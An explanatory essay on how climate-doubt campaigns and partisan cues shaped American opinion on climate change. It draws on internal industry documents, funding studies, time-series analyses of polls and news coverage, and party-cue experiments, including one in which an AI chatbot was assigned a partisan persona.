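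By 2002 the Republican consultant and pollster Frank Luntz was giving the party's politicians similar advice. He wrote in a memo on environmental language that voters believed scientists disagreed about global warming, and would change their own views if they came to think the matter was settled. So he urged Republicans to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Luntz conceded that the scientific debate was closing against them. He also recommended the phrase "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". In 2019 he told a committee of Senate Democrats that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using the memo.

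### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Lewandowsky and colleagues showed that if damage accelerates with warming, greater uncertainty raises the expected loss. The companies instead treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. A 1998 company publication quoted by Supran and Oreskes considered buying insurance against global warming "just in case". It concluded that this was not a good time to buy, because scientific uncertainty left people without a clear understanding of the risks, the Kyoto agreement made the insurance expensive, and nobody could be certain of the benefit.

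This is a mistake about how insurance works. Suppose one homeowner knows the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000, and another cannot tell whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. The second has more reason to insure, because the average of the two possible risks is higher than 1 in 1,000.

The argument about price is sounder. A treaty can cost too much for the warming it prevents, even if the tail risk is serious, so one could accept everything Weitzman wrote about fat tails and still oppose Kyoto. But the companies did not treat economic forecasts with the same suspicion as climate forecasts. An advertorial from 2000 contrasted the unpredictable climate with the "certainty" that badly designed policies would "restrict life itself". Estimates of the treaty's cost were in fact very uncertain. Brulle cites an estimate of up to $120 billion from a study that the Global Climate Coalition sponsored, while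 the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, later said that they had intentionally not fully examined the cost of failing to act.

Exxon's staff had privately considered the tail risk. The 1982 briefing mentioned "potentially catastrophic events that must be considered", including the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea level by 5 metres and flood Florida and Washington, D.C. In 1995 Mobil ran an advertorial titled "The sky is not falling".

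### Sceptical books, think tanks and their funding

Conservative think tanks supplied much of the written case against environmental science. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), in *The Organisation of Denial*, collected 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied or played down environmental problems. Of these, 130 (92 percent) were published by a conservative think tank or had an author or editor connected with one. They also examined 50 conservative think tanks that worked on environmental issues and found that 45 promoted sceptical views.

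The 92 percent figure is for books about the environment in general, not climate alone. A link between an author and a think tank also doesn't show who influenced whom, since a think tank may offer a post to an author who was already sceptical. But the links make it hard to regard these books as the work of scattered, independent critics.

*Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), another study by Brulle, is the source of the best-known figure for the money involved. He identified 118 organisations that opposed action on climate change and found financial records for 91 of them. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. He also found that 140 foundations had given them 5,299 grants worth $558 million in total. Traceable grants from ExxonMobil and from foundations connected with the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, declined after 2007.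 Donors Trust, which lets donors remain anonymous, grew to supply about a quarter of the traceable foundation money.

The $900 million a year covers the whole budgets of groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, which also work on taxes, defence and health care. Some news reports wrongly treated it all as spending on fighting climate policy. Brulle noted in the study that not all of the income went on climate, but he did not estimate how much did. Matthew Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011) estimated that conservative groups and industry associations spent about $259 million on climate and energy in 2009, and environmental groups $394 million. Such estimates involve a lot of guesswork, but the opponents of climate policy probably did not win simply by outspending everyone else.

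In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016), Justin Farrell examined whether corporate funding was associated with what groups casting doubt on climate science wrote. He collected 40,785 texts produced by 164 organisations between 1993 and 2013, and recorded which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. He used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into themes and estimates how much of each text is about each theme. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced material meant to polarise the issue, and their themes changed over time in ways that those of the other groups did not. These results fit the idea that donors shaped the content about as well as they fit the idea that donors chose groups that already wrote what they liked.

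### Court cases and congressional inquiries

In the first big climate fraud case to reach trial, New York State accused Exxon of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future cost of carbon regulation. A judge ruled for the company in December 2019. Many of the later suits by cities, counties and states concern what Exxon told the public about climate science, which was not at issue in the New York case.

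On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court heard arguments in one of them, which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought in 2018 against Exxon and the Canadian company Suncor. The issue was whether local governments can sue oil companies to help cover the costs of climate change, according to *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (Associated Press, 2026). The justices were not deciding whether the companies had deceived anyone. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result.

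The suits could also help historians, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. Brulle thinks legal discovery may be needed to fill the gaps in what researchers know about the Global Climate Coalition, including who controlled it.

The House oversight committee asked oil companies and trade associations for documents in 2021 and later subpoenaed them. In April 2024, Democratic staff from that committee and the Senate Budget Committee published *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, which concluded that the companies privately did not dispute having long understood the link between fossil fuels and warming. Much of the new material concerned recent years, when the companies publicly supported the Paris climate agreement and promoted natural gas as a clean fuel. It therefore adds little about the years when Democrats and Republicans first divided over climate change.

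### Whether the campaigns changed public opinion

In an overview of the research, Brulle (2020) concludes that the organised opposition "successfully influenced cultural perceptions" of climate change. People who ran the campaigns also claimed success. William O'Keefe, the Global Climate Coalition's chief executive, thought the $13 million campaign had been very successful in mobilising opinion against Kyoto. But they had reason to exaggerate, because O'Keefe needed to satisfy the coalition's members and public relations firms needed to win clients.

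The people at the 1998 workshop were much gloomier. Nine years after the coalition's founding, they wrote that their side had "ceded the science" and that environmental groups had convinced the American public. They were encouraged by a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58 percent became more likely to oppose the Kyoto treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change. The survey is weak evidence, because its question gave only one side of the argument. The planners intended to measure public opinion before the campaign and at intervals afterwards, which would have been a better test, but no such results have been found.

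The surveys by Krosnick and colleagues cover the last months of 1997, when the industry's advertising was near its peak. Overall belief in warming hardly changed, while strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. If the advertising had persuaded people directly, it should have changed the views of more than strong partisans. This is only limited evidence in the industry's defense, because television news covered global warming heavily that autumn and belief might have risen more without the advertisements. Most of the advertisements were also about the cost of the treaty.

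Experiments provide some evidence that messages of doubt can work. For *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. The average estimate rose by about 20 percentage points among people who read that 97 percent agree, and fell by about 9 points among people who read about a petition in which thousands of supposed scientists rejected human-caused warming. People who read both ended up about where they had started.

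That experiment measured the immediate effect of a single message on what people thought scientists believe. Luntz assumed that people's own views would follow, but Pasek's finding suggests that many strong Republicans know what scientists believe and still disagree.

There is better evidence that the campaigns influenced politicians. The Global Climate Coalition's chief executive said the group met members of Congress weekly in 1997. In June 2001, three months after President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, White House staff prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition. One was that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". This may have been flattery, and Bush had other reasons to oppose the treaty, but no comparable document connects the campaigns to a change in public opinion.

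If the campaigns worked mainly through politicians, most Americans would have heard the doubts from Republican leaders rather than from the think tanks or companies. Researchers can test this by using news archives to count how often each group appeared in climate coverage.

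## News coverage and poll trends: whether voters followed party leaders

News archives suggest that Americans heard about climate change from politicians much more than from organised sceptics, and from Democrats more than from Republicans. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argued from this record that Republicans became more sceptical in reaction to Democratic leaders' warnings. Other researchers using similar data have given more weight to Republican politicians, conservative broadcasters or the economy.

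### Who appeared in the news

An earlier study by Merkley and Stecula, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), compared the speakers in climate coverage. Politicians took up more of the coverage as the issue became prominent, while organised sceptics received little attention. Democrats appeared more often than Republicans, who sent more mixed signals. If these counts are right, most Americans did not get their doubts directly from the contrarian scientists whom the 1998 planners wanted to put in the news. They may still have got them indirectly, since counting speakers doesn't show where a Republican senator picked up an argument.

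The sociologist Rachel Wetts used plagiarism-detection software to find out which of 1,768 press releases about climate change newspapers had drawn on, according to Climate Social Science Network's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020). The releases came from businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups, and those opposing climate action had more success. This result is compatible with Merkley and Stecula's, although it looks like the opposite, because Wetts measured how often a release succeeded and they measured how much of the coverage each side got. A group that places 20 of its 100 press releases has a higher success rate than one that places 100 of 1,000, but gets only a fifth as many mentions. A release can also oppose a climate bill without doubting the science.

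Democrats also dominate discussion of climate change on social media. Wynes (2022) examined 401,539 tweets that 518 members of Congress posted in the six months before the 2020 election, of which only 5,350 were about climate change. Democrats wrote 92 percent of the 4,881 tweets that supported climate action or awareness, and Republicans wrote all 138 that opposed it.

### What it means for one series to predict another

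To test whether such messages change opinion, researchers need records of what leaders told the public and what the public thought. Records of public opinion are harder to assemble because pollsters change their questions and skip years. Brulle and his collaborators used a method by the political scientist James Stimson, which combines polls into one index by comparing answers to each question only with answers to the same question in other years. Suppose the share of people who call warming a serious problem rises from 40 to 44 percent in one pollster's surveys, while the share who say they worry rises from 60 to 66 percent in another's. Both have risen by a tenth, so the index rises by a tenth, even though the questions are worded differently.

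The next step is to ask whether one series predicts the other. In the simplest version, a researcher forecasts scepticism in each quarter from scepticism in the quarter before, then adds the number of Democratic messages in the quarter before and checks whether the forecast improves:

$$S_t = a + b\,S_{t-1} + c\,D_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $S$ is scepticism, $D$ is the number of Democratic messages, and $e$ is the part of scepticism that the formula doesn't explain. If $c$ is clearly above zero, Democratic messages predict scepticism. The researcher then swaps the two series to see whether scepticism also predicts the messages. Economists call this a Granger test, after Clive Granger.

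A series can pass this test without causing anything, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it. In politics, the usual problem is that several possible causes occur at once. Democratic leaders talk more about the climate when a bill is coming, and so do the bill's opponents. Scepticism might then rise because of the opponents' messages, but if the researcher has measured those messages badly or not at all, the Democrats' messages will appear to be the cause.

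Slow trends cause a different problem, because any two series that drift in the same direction will look related. Republican scepticism and smartphone ownership, for example, both rose between 2007 and 2010. Researchers often deal with this by analysing the change from each quarter to the next instead of the level, but that leaves them with less information about slow influences such as partisan sorting.

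### Concern and conflict in Congress, 2002 to 2010

Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and J. Craig Jenkins published an influential study of this kind in 2012. They combined 74 surveys of 84,086 people into a quarterly index that roughly corresponds to the percentage of Americans who see climate change as a serious threat, according to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a press release from Jenkins's university. The index stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and was below 45 again by the end of 2008.

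One study compared an index of US public concern about climate change with extreme weather, scientific publications, news coverage, advocacy, the economy and elite cues, measured by congressional press releases, votes and hearings on climate. Elite cues had the largest effect. Concern peaked while McCain and some other Republican senators were working with Democrats on legislation, and it fell as Republicans increasingly voted against environmental measures. The economy had the second-largest effect, and extreme weather had none. News coverage also had an effect, but its volume depended mostly on what politicians and advocates were saying.

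Brulle also gave Gore's film much of the credit for the rise in concern, in an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). He credited the publicity it received rather than the number of people who saw it. Brulle and Jenkins's *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) calls the film's effect strong but brief. But concern had begun to rise before the film opened, as it had in Gallup's polls.

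The analysis accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern. That is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers used about 18 measures to explain only 36 quarters. Eighteen columns of random numbers, entered together, would typically account for about half of the variation in a series that short. Two of the three researchers later extended the index to 2013 and again found that elite cues mattered, but this time extreme weather did too. They warned that their fullest model was probably over-fitted, meaning that it had matched chance patterns in the data.

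An index of concern among the whole public is also little help in explaining why the parties divided. Concern rose briefly in the second quarter of 2009, when Democrats in Congress issued a burst of statements supporting the Waxman-Markey bill. The index would rise if the statements made people more concerned regardless of party, but also if they made Democrats much more concerned and Republicans slightly less.

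### The backlash hypothesis

Merkley and Stecula measured scepticism about the science instead of concern, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole. They used nearly 200 polls to build a quarterly series from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one from 1986 to 2014. The yearly series has only 29 points, but it starts before the parties divided. They used a computer program to find party cues in news stories, and tested whether the cues changed before opinion did.

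Cues from politicians were associated with changes in scepticism, and the association was stronger for cues from Democrats. When Democratic messages became more common, scepticism tended to rise, including among Republicans. According to the backlash hypothesis, voters who dislike the Democratic Party repeatedly see its leaders calling for climate action on the news and conclude that it is the other side's cause. These voters would not need to know anything about the science or hear from any Republican politician to react this way.

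This would help explain why Republicans became more sceptical while their own leaders still disagreed. In Gallup's polls, Republicans had already become much less willing to blame human activity for warming by 2008, when the party nominated McCain, a supporter of emission caps. A Pew survey described in the Survey Center on American Life's *Toward a Climate Change Consensus?* also fits this explanation. Only 59 percent of Republicans agreed with their own party on climate change, compared with about 80 percent on immigration, guns and health care. Another 9 percent agreed with the Democrats and 29 percent with neither party, which suggests that many Republicans are surer of their opposition to the Democrats' position than of what they support themselves.

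To get around the problem of timing, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They treat the results as further evidence that people react to the party they oppose as well as to their own. An experiment can isolate the effect of a cue, which a time series can't do. But the parties had been quarrelling over the climate for years by the time they ran it, and reading one more message is unlikely to have the same effect as first learning that Democrats had taken up the cause.

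There are two further reasons to doubt that Republicans were reacting to Democrats' messages. Democrats won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, so they were bound to appear in the news more often just as climate regulation became a real prospect. Republicans may have been reacting to that prospect, or to losing power. Gallup's later figures also fit the backlash hypothesis poorly. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun rose again between 2010 and 2016, even though President Obama spent much of his second term promoting limits on power-plant emissions and the Paris climate agreement. A simple backlash should have made Republicans more sceptical. The recovering economy might have outweighed a backlash, but in that case backlash was not the main influence in those years.

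### Conservative media

Republicans may have heard more from conservative broadcasters, especially Fox News and the radio host Rush Limbaugh, than from politicians of either party. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) used 145 polls to build separate indices of climate concern for Democrats and Republicans. It compared these indices with the number of climate stories in various outlets, using changes over 54 quarters between 2001 and 2014.

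The table shows how far concern moved, in standard deviations, when the number of stories changed by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how much a series typically varies. An asterisk marks results that Carmichael and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

| Climate stories in | Democrats' concern | Republicans' concern |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.59* | 0.11 |
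| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| ABC, CBS and NBC | 0.11 | 0.74* |
| PBS (public television) | 0.54* | −0.74* |
| MSNBC | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* (comedy) | 0.24 | −0.36* |
| CNN | 0.16 | 0.32* |
| Fox News | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Rush Limbaugh | 0.39* | −0.24* |
| NPR (public radio) | 0.51* | 0.25 |

Republicans became less concerned when Limbaugh talked about the climate more, which is consistent with him persuading his listeners. But more climate stories on Fox made no difference to them. Republicans also became less concerned when PBS and comedy shows covered the climate more. Carmichael and colleagues interpret this as a "boomerang" effect, in which Republicans harden their views after hearing the opposing case. Coverage on the big networks and CNN made Republicans more concerned, and the researchers suggest this was because Republicans thought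 those outlets less biased.

But the networks and PBS cover many of the same events, so their story counts probably rise and fall together. A formula that includes two such series often gives them large effects in opposite directions, based on the few quarters in which they differed. The 0.74 and −0.74 for Republicans look a lot like the result of this. The Limbaugh figures have a similar problem, because in them he appears to have moved Democrats more than Republicans. He probably talked about climate change most when everyone else did, and Democrats were probably responding to the rest of the coverage.

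The study also counted stories without coding their content, and it did not test whether coverage changed before opinion did. Because the data covered so few quarters, the researchers had to analyse each group of outlets separately and could not compare the media with the economy in the same model. Economic conditions and war deaths accounted for 52 percent of the variation in Republicans' concern, mostly because of unemployment, while no group of outlets accounted for more than 25 percent.

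Surveys of individuals show more clearly which sources people trusted. Common Dreams (2013) reports on a study of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed in 2008 and 2011. People who used Fox and Limbaugh trusted scientists less, while people who used other news sources trusted them more. Lower trust was in turn associated with less belief in global warming. Some of the difference in trust must come from how people choose their news, since a person who already thinks scientists are biased will find Fox more congenial.

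### Attentive conservatives in the 1990s

Some of the strongest evidence that voters followed party leaders dates from before the parties divided. Tesler found that in the 1990s, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Later, how much political news conservatives took in became perhaps the strongest predictor of their scepticism. Zaller's model predicts this change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives always distrusted climate scientists or that the issue clashed with their values from the start.

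Tesler used evolution as a comparison. Many conservatives reject it despite the agreement among scientists, but following the news had no influence on whether they did. Attention to the news mattered for the issue that politicians were arguing about, so attentive conservatives were not simply more hostile to science, or more stubborn in general, than inattentive ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because people usually learn to doubt evolution from their religion, so the news may have little further effect.

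The pattern for education is similar to the one for attention. *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, includes a graph by Tesler in which more educated liberals and conservatives were further apart on global warming than less educated ones.

This evidence doesn't show which leaders conservatives were reacting to. Someone who followed the news closely in 2009 heard Democrats demanding a climate bill, Republicans attacking it and probably Limbaugh mocking it, often in the same week. Tesler emphasises Republican leaders, partly because of an experiment suggesting that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming. Merkley and Stecula emphasise Democratic leaders because Democrats were in the news more. But a rare message can still be influential, especially if it comes from someone the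 listener trusts. Conservatives could easily have been both following Republican leaders and reacting against Democratic ones, and the time series are too short to measure the relative size of the two effects.

### Whether leaders were following their voters

Politicians might also have been repeating what their voters already believed. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that legislators' attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events, so politicians and the news influence each other.

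Voters' opinions seem to have less influence on what legislators say. Wynes found only a weak relationship between how strongly a legislator's constituents supported climate action and how often the legislator tweeted in favour of it. However, constituents as a whole may be the wrong group to measure, because a Republican in a safe seat has more reason to fear the few who vote in primaries, as Bob Inglis's primary defeat illustrates. Guber describes an older argument that politicians follow the public on the environment only while the public is paying attention, and return to their party factions' preferences once interest fades.

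Tesler's evidence makes it unlikely that Republican leaders in the 1990s were echoing their voters' doubts about climate science. The leaders began disputing the science after the 1994 election, in a decade when the conservatives most likely to notice what their leaders said were still inclined to believe the scientists. The leaders may well have been responding to voters who disliked regulation, or to the companies that would have had to pay for it.

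## Experiments with party cues and unexpected messengers

Experiments can help show whether Republicans who turned against climate policy were following their own leaders or reacting against Democratic ones, which news archives cannot settle. A researcher can give everyone the same message and randomly vary whose name is on it. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would allow, the name caused the difference.

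### The same policy from either party

In 2016 Washington State voted on a ballot measure to tax carbon emissions. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, showed 504 prospective voters politicians' real endorsements of it. Some participants saw that Democrats supported the measure and Republicans opposed it, while others saw the reverse. Democratic voters liked the measure more than Republican voters did, but the difference was larger when Democrats endorsed it. The researchers then ran a preregistered second experiment with 1,178 people. Neither knowledge nor belief in climate change protected people from the effect, and those who knew more about the policy were more divided.

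*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports an earlier experiment by the same three psychologists that gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In 2014 they asked a national panel of 1,056 people about a plan to put a price on carbon. The plan was either a cap on emissions with tradable permits, which is associated with Democrats, or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes, which some conservatives favour. Participants rated their support from −3 to +3 and said whether they would e-mail their member of Congress in favour of the plan.

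| | Democrats propose, Republicans oppose | Republicans propose, Democrats oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average support | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans' average support | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Democrats willing to send an e-mail | 43% | 30% |
| Republicans willing to send an e-mail | 22% | 30% |

When Republicans sponsored the plan, the gap in support shrank from 1.52 points to 0.18, and the gap in willingness to write disappeared. The plan's content mattered less. The carbon tax scored 0.33 points higher than tradable permits, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ in how much they preferred it. Yet 86 percent of participants thought a good citizen should weigh a policy's content more heavily than the parties' positions.

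Everyone in this experiment read that the parties disagreed, so the experiment can't distinguish following one's own party from reacting against the other. Experiments that include a version without party labels suggest that people do react against the other party. Republicans and independents who saw Democratic Party cues became less supportive of the climate provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's main climate law. In a survey of 1,203 people in the rural West, the name "Green New Deal" cut support for a package of climate and social policies by 9 points. Both results fit Merkley and Stecula's backlash hypothesis, at least as a description of how people respond now that the parties have divided.

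In a follow-up article, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) pointed out that belief in climate change, as well as the sponsor, mattered for support in the 2014 experiment. Carbon pricing is also a technical subject on which many people have no firm opinion, so a party label could easily change their views of a permit scheme without changing their views of the climate.

### What people think their peers believe

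Van Boven and colleagues also asked participants to guess how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate the same plan. Participants greatly underestimated each party's support for the other's plan. They put Republicans' support for a Democratic plan at −0.82, when it was −0.07, and Democrats' support for a Republican plan at −0.05, when it was 0.85.

These mistaken guesses could sustain the divide, because a Republican who expects other Republicans to hate a plan has a reason to keep quiet about liking it. In an interview with the researchers, Bob Inglis said that after he spoke about climate change at a Republican conference in Utah, nobody asked a question. He thought people were afraid that a "loudmouth" would attack anyone who did, and said they agreed in private that something had to be done.

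According to the researchers' statistical analysis, the sponsor's party changed people's support mainly by changing what they thought their fellow partisans wanted. This indirect effect was 0.89 points among Democrats and 1.11 among Republicans. Both figures are larger than the total effects, 0.60 and 0.74 points, which is a reason for caution. The researchers also didn't assign beliefs about peers at random, and someone who dislikes a plan may assume that fellow partisans dislike it too. A better test would tell a random half of the participants what their peers really think.

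### Republicans, generals and scientists

An unexpected messenger is a speaker whose message contradicts what the audience expects from someone of that party or profession. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether such speakers correct falsehoods more effectively. They recruited 970 people for a pilot and 1,338 for the main experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. Some then read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

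In an article for The Monkey Cage (2018), Benegal and Scruggs reported that Republicans and independents responded most to the correction from Republicans. This correction shifted their view of how serious climate change is by as much as 15 percent more than the same correction from scientists. Even Democrats agreed with the science more when the correction came from a Republican rather than a Democrat. The Democrats' correction did slightly better than no correction, so on average it caused no backlash. Benegal told UConn Today that people increasingly judge scientists' credibility by party as well.

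In July 2018, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 Mechanical Turk workers an appeal for cleaner energy that stressed either environmental damage or threats to national security. The appeal named Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders or climate scientists as its source, or named no source.

The environmental appeal increased Republicans' belief in the threat and in the scientific consensus when Republican leaders made it. Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale when the same leaders made the security appeal. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more suspicious of the research and more inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax. Democrats hardly responded to any of the speakers,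 because most already gave answers near the top of the scale.

Military leaders persuaded participants overall that climate change threatens national security, but did not change their support for renewable-energy laws or their belief that the climate is changing. An environmental appeal from scientists worked no better than an unsigned one, and a security appeal from scientists reduced both support for the laws and belief in climate change. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that people resent scientists lecturing them about war.

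The findings about Republicans are fragile. Bolsen and colleagues compared each of the eight signed appeals with an unsigned counterpart on seven questions, which makes 56 comparisons among Republicans alone. They treated some results as meaningful at the 10 percent level, where chance would be expected to produce five or six apparent effects, and they describe seven. The results point in the same direction as those of Benegal and Scruggs, but the sizes of the effects deserve little confidence.

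Other research suggests that scientists lose their influence only after an issue has become partisan. Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine similar experiments on international issues, including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. They attributed an expert view to Republican experts, Democratic experts or experts with no stated party. When the parties' voters were not far apart and many people did not yet share the expert view, any of these experts could change opinions, even those from the opposing party. On polarised issues, people resisted experts with no stated party and responded only to messages with a party label. If the same was true in the past, scientists might have persuaded Republicans in the early 1990s without help from Republican politicians.

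### Why an unexpected speaker might persuade

A politician who contradicts the party risks losing donors, allies and the next primary. A listener can reasonably take that risk as a sign that the speaker may have found the evidence convincing, which a statement without such risk doesn't provide. Bolsen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results, as do Benegal and Scruggs.

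The rules of probability make the argument more exact. Let $D$ mean that climate change is a serious danger, $N$ that it is not, and $w$ that a particular politician warns about it. A listener who hears the warning should update as follows:

$$\frac{P(D \mid w)}{P(N \mid w)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(w \mid D)}{P(w \mid N)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the politician would be to give the warning if the danger were real and if it were not. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real, and that a Democrat would warn about it 95 percent of the time if it were real and 90 percent of the time if it were not. A Democrat's warning then raises the listener's estimate only to 31 percent. If a Republican would give the warning 20 percent of the time if the danger were real and 2 percent of the time if it were not, a Republican's warning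 raises the estimate to 81 percent.

The calculation involves no bias, so a Republican who ignores Democrats and listens to Republicans on climate may be reasoning well. But the result depends on what the listener thinks the speaker's motives are. If the listener decides that the Republican speaker wants praise from journalists or a job with an environmental group, the last fraction falls towards one and the warning becomes less persuasive.

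Cultural cognition offers a different explanation, in which a Republican speaker persuades other Republicans by showing them that they can accept the science without betraying their side. Benegal and Scruggs' experiment gives some evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because Democrats did not need that reassurance and a Republican still persuaded them more than a Democrat did. In the carbon-pricing experiment, however, Democrats liked a plan less when Republicans proposed it. Those Democrats had also read that their own party opposed the plan, so they were weighing two cues.

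*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the effect of surprise when the speaker had nothing to lose. In the experiment, 1,983 American adults each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it briefly with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant. A model from the participant's own party that disagreed, or one from the other party that agreed, went against the usual expectations.

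The conversations changed how people saw the parties. Affective polarization, the gap in warmth people feel towards their own party and the other, averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Talking to a model from the other party that agreed with them reduced the gap by 5.3 points, compared with talking to a model from their own party that agreed. Talking to a model from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points against the same baseline. People also thought the parties were closer together on the issue, but they did not change their own positions, and they found the surprising conversations less satisfying.

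Kim and colleagues questioned 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. By then all the effects had gone except one. People whose own side had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own view.

A chatbot can't lose an elected seat for dissenting, so its dissent carries little information about who is right. If statements are more persuasive when the speaker risks something by making them, participants would be expected to keep their positions, as they did. But they would probably also have kept them after any brief conversation about an issue they had chosen because it mattered to them, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

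### Advertisements in Missouri and Georgia

The best-known test outside the laboratory took place in the summer of 2019. According to The Journalist's Resource, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale ran advertisements for a month on Facebook, YouTube and other websites in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They randomly chose which postal codes would receive the advertisements. The speakers were the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, who talked about military bases threatened by rising seas; the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe; Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a centrist think tank; and Inglis.

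After the campaign, the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas that had received the videos. People in those areas saw about seven videos on average. Among Republicans there, 40 percent thought global warming was happening, compared with 33 percent elsewhere. They were also more likely to think humans were causing it (29 percent compared with 19) and to expect it to harm future generations (41 percent compared with 25). Democrats were not the intended audience, but their answers also differed, by 6 points on whether warming was happening and 9 on whether humans were causing it. Because these differences were close to those among Republicans, the videos did not obviously widen the partisan gap or narrow it by much.

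Only 540 respondents were Republicans. If they were split evenly between the two sets of postal codes, the margin of error on a difference between the groups is about 8 points, or slightly more because the researchers randomised whole areas instead of individuals. The 7-point difference on whether warming is happening could therefore be due to chance. The 10-point and 16-point differences are less likely to be. The study did not measure how long any of these differences lasted.

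*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data and reproduced the 7-point difference among Republicans. It found no average effect among white respondents of all parties, but a gain of about 22 points among Black respondents and one of 23 points among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 55 to 64 were 8 points less likely to accept warming if they lived in an area with the advertisements. Most Republicans are white, so the advertisements may have made other white respondents less likely to accept warming, or some of these estimates may be mostly noise.

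Harinen and colleagues also trained a program to predict who would respond well or badly. Belief was 64 points higher with the advertisements among the tenth of people predicted to respond best, and 45 points lower among the tenth predicted to respond worst. Those figures are almost certainly exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested the program on samples in which the same respondent could appear several times. More than half of the people in a typical test group would also have been in the training group. Some people may have reacted badly, but the data can't show how many did.

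### Attention, replies and party discipline

Survey participants read a message because the task requires it, but voters can ignore it. In experiments by Carnes (2025) and a colleague, political postcards changed attitudes in a survey only when participants had to pay attention to them. The researchers then tried postcards with eye-catching scratch-off panels in a real campaign, and these did no better than ordinary ones.

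Messages also change people's stated attitudes more easily than their actions. A team that included the sociologist Robb Willer found several messages that changed climate attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans, but none that made people more willing to donate to environmental organisations, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*.

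Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy, such as writing to a representative, on 31,324 Americans. Van Boven, Sherman and a colleague designed one that used cues from both parties. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement, it told participants about the infrastructure law that Congress had passed with votes from both parties, and showed them videos of President Biden and the Republican senator Rob Portman. Portman's video was about speeding up building permits, so the treatment did not test the effect of a Republican taking a risk by warning about the climate. Goldwert and colleagues single out two other treatments as the most effective. One stressed that collective action works and feels good, and increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The other appealed to the purity of American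 nature, and had positive effects even among Republicans.

In politics, other Republicans would also reply to a dissenting Republican. The experiment by Bolsen and colleagues included no replies to the Republican leaders, and Benegal and Scruggs presented the correction last. Voters would usually hear the dissenter once and the rest of the party many times. In Wynes's study of congressional tweets, Republicans seldom tweeted in support of climate action.

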